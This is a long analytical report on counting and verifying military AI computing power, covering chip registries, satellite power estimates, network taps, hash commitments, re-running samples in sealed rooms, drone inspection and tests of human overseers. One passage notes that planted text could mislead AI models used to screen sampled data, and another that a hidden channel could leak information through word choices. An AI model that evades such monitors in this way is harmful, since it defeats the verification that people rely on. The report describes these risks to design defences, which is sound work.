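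The inventory starts with factory production records, because fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Suppliers' records provide a check on what the factories declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need. An H100 uses five stacks of it, so a manufacturer that bought 500,000 stacks and declared 80,000 finished H100s would have to account for the other 100,000 stacks.

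**Sales and exports.** Inspectors would then follow the chips to the companies that build servers, and on to the buyers. Customs records can show when a shipment crosses a border. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The Decoder notes that these totals are uncertain, because manufacturers often don't disclose exact sales and Epoch relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Inspectors with a right to see invoices could produce more accurate counts.

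Under a chip registry, owners would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and would update the entry after a sale. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year.

A chip can help confirm its own location by replying to servers in several known places. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed up the signal. The chip signs the reply with a secret key to prove its identity, but anyone who extracts the key can make a different device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would resist the most capable states, and they expect secure new ones to take at least two years. Even a genuine reply gives only a rough location, which might not distinguish an army base from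 a business park across the road.

Inspectors visiting a site can check a random sample of its chips instead of every one. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 2 per cent of them are missing, a random check of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and seals can monitor the chips between visits. Baker also suggests a rule from nuclear inspections that would require a site to keep new chips for a minimum period, so the operator can't always claim to have just shipped the ones an inspector asks to see. Inspectors can also compare the building with its plans to look for secret rooms, and watch the exits while colleagues search.

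**Reconciliation.** Finally, inspectors subtract the chips they have found, and those that owners have scrapped, from the number that factories made. Owners would have to keep broken chips or let inspectors watch their destruction, since otherwise they could explain any gap by saying the chips had failed. Small errors matter, as they did with South Africa's uranium, because one per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough to fill several large data centres.

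### What satellites and permits reveal

States that can't send inspectors can still observe data centres from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From that they work out the site's IT power, the electricity its computers can use. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

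American data centres normally need air-quality permits because their backup generators burn diesel. The permit applications may give the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints. Drones with thermal cameras can help show when a site has started operating. Company announcements are less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared them with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies.

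| What analysts estimated | Published accuracy | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| A site's IT power | Within a factor of 1.4 in about 80 per cent of cases | Epoch AI adjusted its model using some of the data it then tested it on |
| IT power from cooling equipment alone | Between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value | Many of the reference values are also estimates |
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity in Epoch AI's database | 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent | Most of the sites are in the United States |
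| Whether a building is a data centre, from satellite images | Found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it | One researcher's test on a small sample |

Mistakes can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

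Small sites are the main obstacle to counting a military's computing power. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features from outside. Computing sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw steady power all day too.

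A hundred chips could still do a lot of military work. At a tenth of their peak speed, 100 H100s running a model with 100 billion weights could process 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second, or more than four million 1,000-token intelligence reports a day. Satellites can reveal whether a military is building a huge training centre, but they are therefore a poor way to find the computers that help it choose targets.

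### From megawatts to operations

Analysts can estimate how much computing a site can do from how much power it can use. Suppose a data centre supplies 100 MW to its computers and each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the power for the rest of the server and the network. The site can then run about 71,000 chips. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that, the site performs about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

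The 1.4 kW figure is reasonable for an H100. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, for a total of 1.45 kW before cooling. If the 100 MW is the whole site's supply, Epoch AI's usual allowances raise the figure to between 1.7 and 2.0 kW per chip, and the site can run only 50,000 to 57,000 chips.

The speed is more out of date. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but nearly twice as many with the 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 kW each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each.

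| Case for a 100 MW site | Power per H100-equivalent | Peak operations per second | Share of peak achieved | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling included, low use | 2.0 kW | 10^15 | 20% | 50,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Low use | 1.4 kW | 10^15 | 20% | 71,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Starting example | 1.4 kW | 10^15 | 40% | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| High use | 1.4 kW | 10^15 | 60% | 71,000 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
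| 8-bit numbers | 1.4 kW | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | 71,000 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Omaha's projected chips for 2028, 8-bit numbers | 0.44 kW | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | 229,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

The highest result is about 18 times the lowest. A power estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction matters much less, since it would put the starting example between 51,000 and 100,000 chips. An analyst who wants a better answer should therefore find out which chips the site uses before measuring its power more precisely.

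Electricity bills can mislead too. Epoch AI finds that a data centre's average power use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who mistook an average of 70 MW for the site's full capacity would count 50,000 chips instead of 71,000. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) demonstrates that different amounts of computing can produce the same power trace, so even a perfect meter would leave some doubt.

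How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the estimate is used for. If a treaty banned training runs above 10^24 operations, this site could exceed the limit in about ten hours in the starting example and in little more than a day in the lowest case, so inspectors would know to monitor it either way. But a government trying to judge whether a rival's military has twice its own computing power would learn very little from an estimate this rough.

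### Tracking chips rather than buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips, and using searches for secret data centres only as a supplement. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites, so limiting the size of each building might achieve little. Chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, and they come from a few factories. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* repeats the recommendation. It says governments could start human inspections almost immediately, while secure location checks still need better protection against tampering.

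Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focus mostly on controlling chips that inspectors already know about. One of the eight, a list from 2024, contains ten verification methods. A state can use five of these methods, including satellite images, customs data and financial intelligence, without the other side's permission. Another three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and the last two depend on rules for the chips themselves.

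The strictest of these proposals is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), designed for a coalition led by the United States and China. It goes further than registration and bans any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed and 40 per cent utilisation used in the example above, they would take roughly five years to perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run.

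A cluster that small draws about 22 kW, and satellites start to become unreliable below a threshold more than 600 times as high. The draft therefore also relies on other evidence, including supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The gap may also widen. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 1,100 in two years, and could move to a site that satellites might well miss.

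Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are answering the objection that nobody needs to hunt for old chips because new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power. Their argument is persuasive for military uses, because an ageing chip can run a finished targeting model until the chip fails, even if it is no use for training the largest models.

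### Data centres on military bases

Scher and Thiergart's appendix also lists "No colocation with sensitive military facilities" as a possible measure, though the 2026 summary leaves it out. An inspector who has to cross an air base to count chips may see aircraft and defences that have nothing to do with AI, which gives the host a reasonable excuse to refuse the inspection. Keeping the chips elsewhere removes that excuse.

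The United States is moving in the opposite direction. In October 2025 the Air Force offered developers land for data centres at five bases (Mesch, 2025, *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*). According to the notice, the sites were for commercial rather than military use, although the Air Force might buy services from them. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* states that private companies would own the data centres.

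The Army followed in March 2026, when it announced exclusive negotiations with the investment firm Carlyle over 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and with the developer CyrusOne over 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*). The Army would provide land in exchange for access to computing power (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). In late November, it invited proposals for nine more sites, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

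These arrangements make a data centre's address a poor guide to who uses its chips. Counting every chip at Fort Bliss as military would overstate the Army's computing power, while treating the site as purely commercial would leave out the Army's share. Utility records may also reveal less than usual, because the November notice required proposed data centres to have their own power generation. According to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026), developers would have to be able to keep a base running for 14 days if the public grid failed. However, a power plant is visible in satellite images and normally needs an air-quality permit.

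The Army has sensible reasons for wanting the projects, which give it computing power and a more secure electricity supply from land it isn't using, at no upfront cost to taxpayers. It could keep those benefits and make the sites easier to check if the leases for the nine new sites required a separate entrance, a register of chips and tenants, and access for congressional auditors. The Army is better placed to insist on such terms before it signs than after a company has spent billions of dollars on the building.

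### What weakens the count

When a country makes its own chips, outsiders lose some of the best records for counting them. Invoices from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC don't cover chips from Chinese factories, and outside inspectors can't visit those factories without China's consent. Outsiders can still find the biggest data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Chinese chips generally do less computing per watt, so an analyst who judged such a site by its power use and assumed Nvidia hardware would overestimate its capacity.

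Because chips can be smuggled, sales records don't always show where they are. The factory's records and the first invoice can both be accurate even if a later owner has resold the chips to another country. A visit to the registered address would reveal that the chips were gone, but not where they went. The number of chips that matters to a military may also be far smaller than the error in the global count, since a few hundred smuggled chips would hardly show up against 20.2 million.

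Spreading chips across several sites makes both the chips and the buildings harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that several centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Sites can also be deliberately hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that underwater sites are possible but hard to maintain, and that ordinary-looking industrial buildings are the easiest option. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking the suppliers of the other specialised equipment a hidden data centre would need.

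Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about new chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. This assumes that every country with a relevant factory takes part and doesn't cheat. The two researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

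Rented chips may be the biggest gap in a count of military computing power. The chips stay in a commercial building, and a registry correctly lists the cloud company as their owner. The armed forces might use 1 per cent of them this month and 30 per cent during a war. Epoch AI often can't work out who uses a data centre, or how much of it they use, even after analysing the site thoroughly. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, but only two would make computing providers check who their customers are.

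There are three totals to count: the chips a military owns, the capacity it has rented, and the capacity the state could requisition in an emergency. Auditors can check owned chips against purchases, including any budget for state-owned computers, and rented capacity against contracts. The capacity the state could requisition might include almost every chip in the country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that states may often trust their intelligence agencies to find a rival's important military sites, and so may not need to check civilian chips. That is plausible for a dedicated military data centre, but much less so for a rented share of a commercial one.

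An inventory would miss the chips in classified facilities, although inspectors might still be able to work out the maximum number there. If they knew how many chips the country had received and had found all the others, the classified sites could hold no more than the remainder. At present that maximum would be too high to be useful. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips worldwide might remain unaccounted for, enough to fill 14 sites like the one in the example. A legislature could get a much better figure for its own country by sending cleared auditors to count the machines and publish only the total, but a rival would have to decide whether to trust the auditors.

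### What a complete count would leave out

If inspectors found every chip despite these problems, they could test a ministry's claim that it had no large training cluster, or notice that a supposedly small programme had 50,000 chips. They would still need to check the workloads separately to find out what the chips were doing.

Counting a military's computing power would not show who directs its use. A registry might correctly list a cloud company as the owner and the Army as the tenant without showing which commander can run a targeting model, who approved its use or who can order it stopped. Two countries could have identical inventories even if a legislative committee had examined every military use in one and no civilian outside the chain of command had examined any in the other.

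## Can inspectors check what military computers and models do without learning secrets?

After inspectors have counted the chips in a military's declared data centre, they want to know what the chips are doing, but the military wants to protect its models, its intelligence and the questions its officers ask. Engineers could probably build a system that gives the inspectors a yes-or-no answer and little else, although most of its parts still need testing against a capable opponent. Checking the software inside a drone is much harder.

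### Ways to watch a declared site

Inspectors could draw on five main kinds of technical evidence, and each requires somebody to trust a device.

| Method | What it measures | Who must trust what | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | Data entering and leaving the site | The owner must trust that the monitors leak nothing, and the inspector that no cable bypasses them | Whether results leaving the site match the declared work | The parts are mostly on sale, but the whole system needs building and testing |
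| Classification from power or traffic | Electricity use, heat and patterns of communication | The inspector must trust the meters | The rough type of work, such as training or inference | Researchers have demonstrated it, but it is imprecise |
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared model and inputs produce the recorded outputs | Each side must trust its own computer in a sealed room | Whether the sampled work was what the owner declared | It works on small models |
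| Trusted execution environments | The code that a chip loaded | Both sides must trust the chip's maker | Whether a named program ran on a genuine chip | They are on sale, but a powerful state could probably break them |
| Other features built into chips | Whether software or a job has approval | Both sides must trust the maker and whoever grants approval | Whether the chip can run unapproved work | Some exist, but the strictest are still proposals |

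Network monitoring works because an army can't use the result of a computation until it leaves the machine. A network tap copies the data on a cable, and stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of what the data centre costs. Taps between the chips inside would show more, but those links are much faster, and Baker and colleagues warn that capturing all of their traffic would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. They add that taps are useful only if the owner leaves the data unencrypted or shares the key.

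Power meters are simpler to install. Baker and colleagues propose comparing a site's electricity use with the work it declares. If the declared jobs run oddly slowly or use too much power, the chips may be doing something else as well. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a demonstration in which a version of the AI model Claude classified a machine as training or running a model, using data such as its power, memory use and temperature. This might give a useful early warning, but a meter can't show whether a model is being trained to recognise tumours or tanks.

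A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to see into. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An inspector who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. The technology, sold as "confidential computing", also lets two organisations run a test without showing each other their data. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such a test, according to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*.

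Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't assume it can protect state secrets, because its designers weren't trying to keep out a great power. Past security failures support his caution. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology and related security features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the version on Nvidia's H100 the most relevant to AI governance, because it sits on the AI chip itself, but still says the technology needs more research and development.

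Chips could also enforce rules. Many already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could in principle make the chip sign a record of every job, so that the owner couldn't leave one out. Some researchers would also make chips slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a licence. Few armies would accept chips that a rival could switch off, so Baker and colleagues also describe a version in which the inspector sees each licence but can't refuse it. Existing chips may never be secure enough for any of this, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

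### Three proposals

In July 2025 a group led from Oxford published a long study of how states could combine such methods, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- developers will be able to train large models across many small sites
- better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing that a given ability requires
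- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work
- future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

Despite these assumptions, Harack and colleagues found that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A crash programme might cover a few key sites in about a year, and a sturdier system covering more chips would probably take one to three years. These are expert judgements, and the study assumed the political will they depend on.

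In the study's design, the machines at each site produce a tamper-evident record of their work, using either confidential computing or special network equipment. The owner later takes the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together, where software checks the data against the rules. The study also recommends research into data centres in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed locations while inspectors continued to monitor the computing inside.

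Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The three technical layers are chip security features, network taps, and analog sensors combined with re-running computations. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The researchers describe the layers as largely independent, but whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on many of the same employees, so a state that frightened those employees would weaken both. The researchers also expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

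In a June 2026 working paper, Cankaya considers what engineers could add to existing data centres without waiting for new chips. The paper is an early draft, and Cankaya invites corrections. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

| Point of disagreement | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Cankaya |
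|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | One of two promising routes | One layer of six, with severe weaknesses | Avoid relying on them |
| Where the checking happens | A neutral data centre | A small trusted cluster, on or off the site | A sealed room at the owner's site |
| What inspectors should detect | Depends on the agreement | Large-scale violations, with some margin of error | Any individual run of a model, through random checks |
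| Role of people | Useful alongside technology, but too unreliable to carry an agreement alone | The basis of three layers | Guarding and inspecting the equipment |
| Time needed | About one to three years | No date, but substantial research first | Installation should take weeks or months |

Cankaya has the better argument about chips when the two sides are rival militaries. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding parts or altering its layout. Nuclear arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. But a legislature and its own armed forces may both trust the same chipmaker, so confidential computing could be more useful at home than between rivals.

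The margin of error also matters more for military work, because a targeting model could run on the small share of computing that a treaty about very large training runs might leave unaccounted for.

### Following one claim

In Cankaya's design, inspectors would test a claim by the military, such as "this military cluster runs only the approved model", in several steps, starting with a cryptographic hash of the model.

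A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one of a model's billions of weights gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a good formula, or to recover a model from its hash. If the military gives inspectors the hash of the approved model, it commits itself to that model without revealing the weights. (Anyone could recognise the hash of a public model, so the military might mix in a secret random number first.)

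What a model does depends on the instructions and software around it as well as its weights, so the commitment has to cover all three, and Cankaya would have the parties approve them all. Every update would produce a new hash and need a new approval, which could be a burden for an army that changes its software weekly.

Next, taps on the cluster's outside links log the traffic by dividing it into blocks, calculating a hash of each and sending only the hashes to the inspectors. The military keeps the original data and an index showing which blocks contain which questions and answers.

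The military will worry that the inspectors' taps could smuggle out secrets, so a glass splitter gives it a copy of everything the taps send. It can then recalculate the hashes and check that the taps sent nothing else. The signal also passes through equipment that turns the light into electricity and back again, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for such taps.

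The inspectors then choose hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. If a share *p* of the answers came from another model and the inspectors check *n* answers, their chance of finding at least one of those is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 checks, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching a military that used another model for one answer in 1,000. They don't need more checks for a larger cluster, and one failed check is enough to expose the cheating.

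But a military might need an unapproved model only rarely. If ten of a million daily answers came from such a model, checking 3,000 answers would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding any of the ten. Repeating the checks daily would raise the chance to about 95 per cent over 100 days, but a short war might end before then.

The re-running happens in a sealed room at the site, with no internet connection. The room contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by the military, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each cluster confirms that the data match the recorded hashes, runs the approved model on the recorded question and compares the answers. The inspectors can even use fast chips they don't trust to run the model. A simple device they do trust gives the fast chip the question but not the recorded answer, so the chip can't copy it.

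Re-running a model honestly can give a different answer, because chips round numbers as they calculate. If a chip kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, but adding the two small numbers first would give 101. Such a difference occasionally changes the model's next word. Someone cheating could blame a mismatch on rounding, or hide a message in the choice between two plausible words.

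*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes accepting small numerical differences caused by rounding. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead measures how well an approved computation predicts each output, to bound how much hidden information the output could carry. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya argues for requiring an exact match. The owner would have to record the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes while the model is running. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a model with four billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

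Finally, the three clusters compare their results and release a yes or no if they agree. This works much like the information barriers that arms control researchers designed for warheads. If the military can't produce data that match a recorded hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, investigators have to find out whether the cause was cheating or a fault. If the three clusters disagree, they release nothing and the disagreement leads to an investigation. A method called *Verde* (2025) could help because it narrows a dispute between two computers to a single operation that a referee can repeat with little computation.

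Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. The military would prove mathematically that the approved model had produced an answer, and the inspectors' machines would never handle the military's data. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 such checks would keep one chip busy for 28 days, or 28 chips for a day. A large data centre could spare the chips, but bigger models take longer, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof is still unsolved.

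A yes would be good evidence about the sampled answers, but weaker evidence that no other model ran. Data can also leak through radio waves or power cables, and Cankaya thinks engineers should aim to keep such leaks below kilobits per second because eliminating them is much harder. At one kilobit per second, sending out a 200-gigabyte model would take about 50 years. But latitude and longitude fit into 64 bits, so the same leak could carry about 15 target locations every second. A defence that would prevent model theft might therefore not stop a secret targeting model from sending out its results.

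The approved model might also be doing a forbidden job. Harack and colleagues point out that a request to find software vulnerabilities could come from a security tester or a criminal, and the answer might be the same for both. Similarly, a list of vehicles on a road could help an officer plan an evacuation or an air strike. Cankaya suggests that other AI models could read the sampled data in the sealed room and report suspicious uses. Unlike matching a hash, this would require judgement, and someone could plant text in the data to mislead the models.

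A legislature needs much less of this technology than a rival state, because it can send cleared auditors to read the data. It mainly needs to know that the ministry hasn't edited its records before the auditors arrive. If the ministry sent the auditors a hash of its usage logs every night, they could detect any later change without seeing the logs before the audit. Congress could require this now, without waiting for new chips. But the hash wouldn't reveal jobs the ministry never logged, so the auditors would still need independent evidence of what the machines had done.

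### AI inside weapons

Most of these methods don't suit a drone. Network taps can catch undeclared work in a data centre because the results have to leave it, but a drone can use its results on board to steer or release a bomb. It also carries few chips, and inspectors may have no access to it for the whole war.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a CSET paper, proposed a way to inspect a drone without seeing all its software. A drone has many subsystems, such as navigation, communications and firing. Its owner could keep most of them secret in "quarantine zones", where inspectors would assume that AI might be in control. The firing subsystem would be a "verification zone", open to inspectors, who would trace every instruction that could fire the weapon. If any could come from a quarantine zone, they would have to assume that AI could give the order.

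This narrows the inspection to the part that matters most, but Harack and colleagues note that the command to fire could come from a remote automated system rather than a person. The drone would at least have to stay in contact with that system, which would limit its range and make it vulnerable to jamming.

The owner could also change the software after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt suggested recording a hash of the approved code and monitoring the faint radiation that electronics give off for signs that different code was running. Four years later, Harack and colleagues still considered the radiation method very speculative.

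Harack and colleagues examined several other approaches. An owner could show that a weapon's processor, memory or power supply was too weak for full autonomy, but nearly any detail of the design might help an enemy defeat the weapon. Or both sides could watch technicians load an approved model in a secure facility. The weapon would encrypt the model with its own key and keep a fingerprint that inspectors could check later, perhaps even in the wreckage. Harack and colleagues know of no hardware that can do this, and they estimate very roughly that it would take several years to develop. A stricter version would lock each weapon permanently to one model, but this would also prevent the owner from fixing faults.

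The most practical of these ideas dates from 2013, when Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons keep records of their use, which the owner would commit to at the time and reveal later. Each day or week, an army could send out a combined commitment for all its weapons without revealing how many it was operating. Investigators might see the records only years after a war, but officers who expected them to be examined might behave more carefully. Judging whether an attack was lawful without showing investigators other secrets is harder. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious work.

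### Time to judge a target

Even complete access to a weapon's software wouldn't show whether a person had a real chance to judge a target. An inspector might confirm that a targeting program can't pass a target to a weapon until an officer presses a button. If the program proposes 240 targets in a 12-hour shift, a single officer has an average of three minutes for each. If the commander then gives the same officer a second screen with another 240 targets, the average falls to 90 seconds, even though the software and its hash haven't changed.

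Inspecting software can sometimes show that it made it impossible for an officer to judge a target. If the program approves a target automatically after five seconds, or shows a score but never the image behind it, the inspector can object without meeting any officers. But inspecting the software can't show that an officer did judge the target, because that depends on staffing, training, fatigue, the other intelligence available and whether superiors punish people who say no.

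Usage logs would help more than the code, since they could show how long each proposal was on the screen and how often officers rejected one. But an officer who took three minutes may have spent most of that time on something else, and a compulsory delay doesn't ensure that the officer uses it to review the proposal. A low rejection rate might mean that officers were careless or that the software was usually right. An observer would learn more by sitting with the officers during a busy shift, or by secretly adding known mistakes to the proposals and counting how many the officers caught.

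### What a signed approval proves

The same problem arises higher up the chain of command, where officials approve whole systems instead of single targets. An official approves a record by signing it digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed the record and that the record hasn't changed since. If the ministry also sends a hash of the record to an outside body, it can't easily backdate the approval.

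The signature doesn't prove that the official signed personally, since an assistant might have used the key. It also doesn't prove that the official read the test results, understood them or could have refused without losing their job. Three valid signatures approving an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 would show that the Pentagon had followed this part of its procedure, but not that anyone outside the Pentagon had agreed.

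Signed logs are still useful because they give auditors names and dates, and a missing signature can reveal that someone skipped a required step. But auditors of approval records also have to find out what each signer knew and who could dismiss that person.

A log of President Bush's surveillance programme could have been almost flawless, with a genuine presidential signature on every renewal and an accurate note that officials had briefed Senator Rockefeller, but it would not have shown that Rockefeller felt unable to evaluate what they told him.

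## How can the overseers themselves be tested?

Outsiders can test an overseer by looking for results that an honest body would produce much more often than a captured one. A clean annual report doesn't qualify, because either body would publish one. Each of the tests below can mislead, but an overseer that does well on several deserves a good deal of trust.

### Results that are hard to fake

An adverse finding is the most convincing evidence of an overseer's independence when it denies the military something it wanted. In August 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, after tests showed only marginal improvements over existing weapons. Counting such findings can still mislead, because an overseer under the military's influence can stage a rejection of something the military doesn't mind losing,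 while an effective overseer may deter bad ideas before they reach a hearing.

A log of the records an overseer requested and didn't get can expose obstruction. From 2010 the FBI withheld some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, arguing that other laws restricted access to them. Congress began requiring the inspector general to report each refusal within five days, which gave legislators dated examples. In 2016 Congress passed a law confirming that inspectors general may see their agencies' records. But the log will also be empty if an overseer never requests records the agency would rather withhold, so outsiders also need to know what the overseer asked for.

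Repeating an audit can reveal checks that the first auditor skipped. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US watchdog, re-examines some of accounting firms' audits. In 46 per cent of those it reviewed in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, since the board picks many for their risk. Agreement between two auditors means less if both come from the same small group of people with security clearances.

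Investigators can plant an irregularity and see whether the overseer notices. In 2007 GAO tested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by applying for a licence to buy radioactive material on behalf of a company that existed only on paper. The commission issued the licence within 28 days. The investigators also applied to Maryland's regulators, but withdrew that application when officials said they would visit the premises.

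A legislature could test an auditor of military AI in a similar way. It and a senior defence official could agree to insert a few false approval records, such as one with a missing safety test, and give a sealed list of them to a third party. They should plant errors only in paperwork, never in a working weapon. But if somebody warns the auditor, it can report the planted errors and go on ignoring the real ones.

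Whoever controls an overseer's budget and appointments could punish it. INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, includes secure tenure and adequate resources among its principles of independence. In November 2021 Sierra Leone's president suspended the auditor general, Lara Taylor-Pearce, weeks before her annual report was due. Such a suspension suggests that the office is poorly protected, but the person holding it may have been doing the job well, because leaders have little reason to remove an overseer who never causes trouble. Budget threats also need careful interpretation, since they may not be carried out. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's funding almost in half, but Congress eventually kept it level.

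Career moves between overseers and the organisations they oversee may reveal a motive for leniency. GAO found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former senior and procurement officials of the Defense Department in 2019. Whether such moves corrupt decisions seems to depend on the job. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases than their peers, perhaps to show off their skills.

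The slowest test is to compare an overseer's old reports with records that become available later. In 2007 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of parliamentarians, reported no evidence that British agencies were complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of detainees without legal process. In 2018, after a much larger inquiry, the committee identified 28 cases in which the agencies had suggested or planned rendition operations, or agreed to ones that others proposed. It also disclosed that the prime minister had refused to let it question some of the officers involved.

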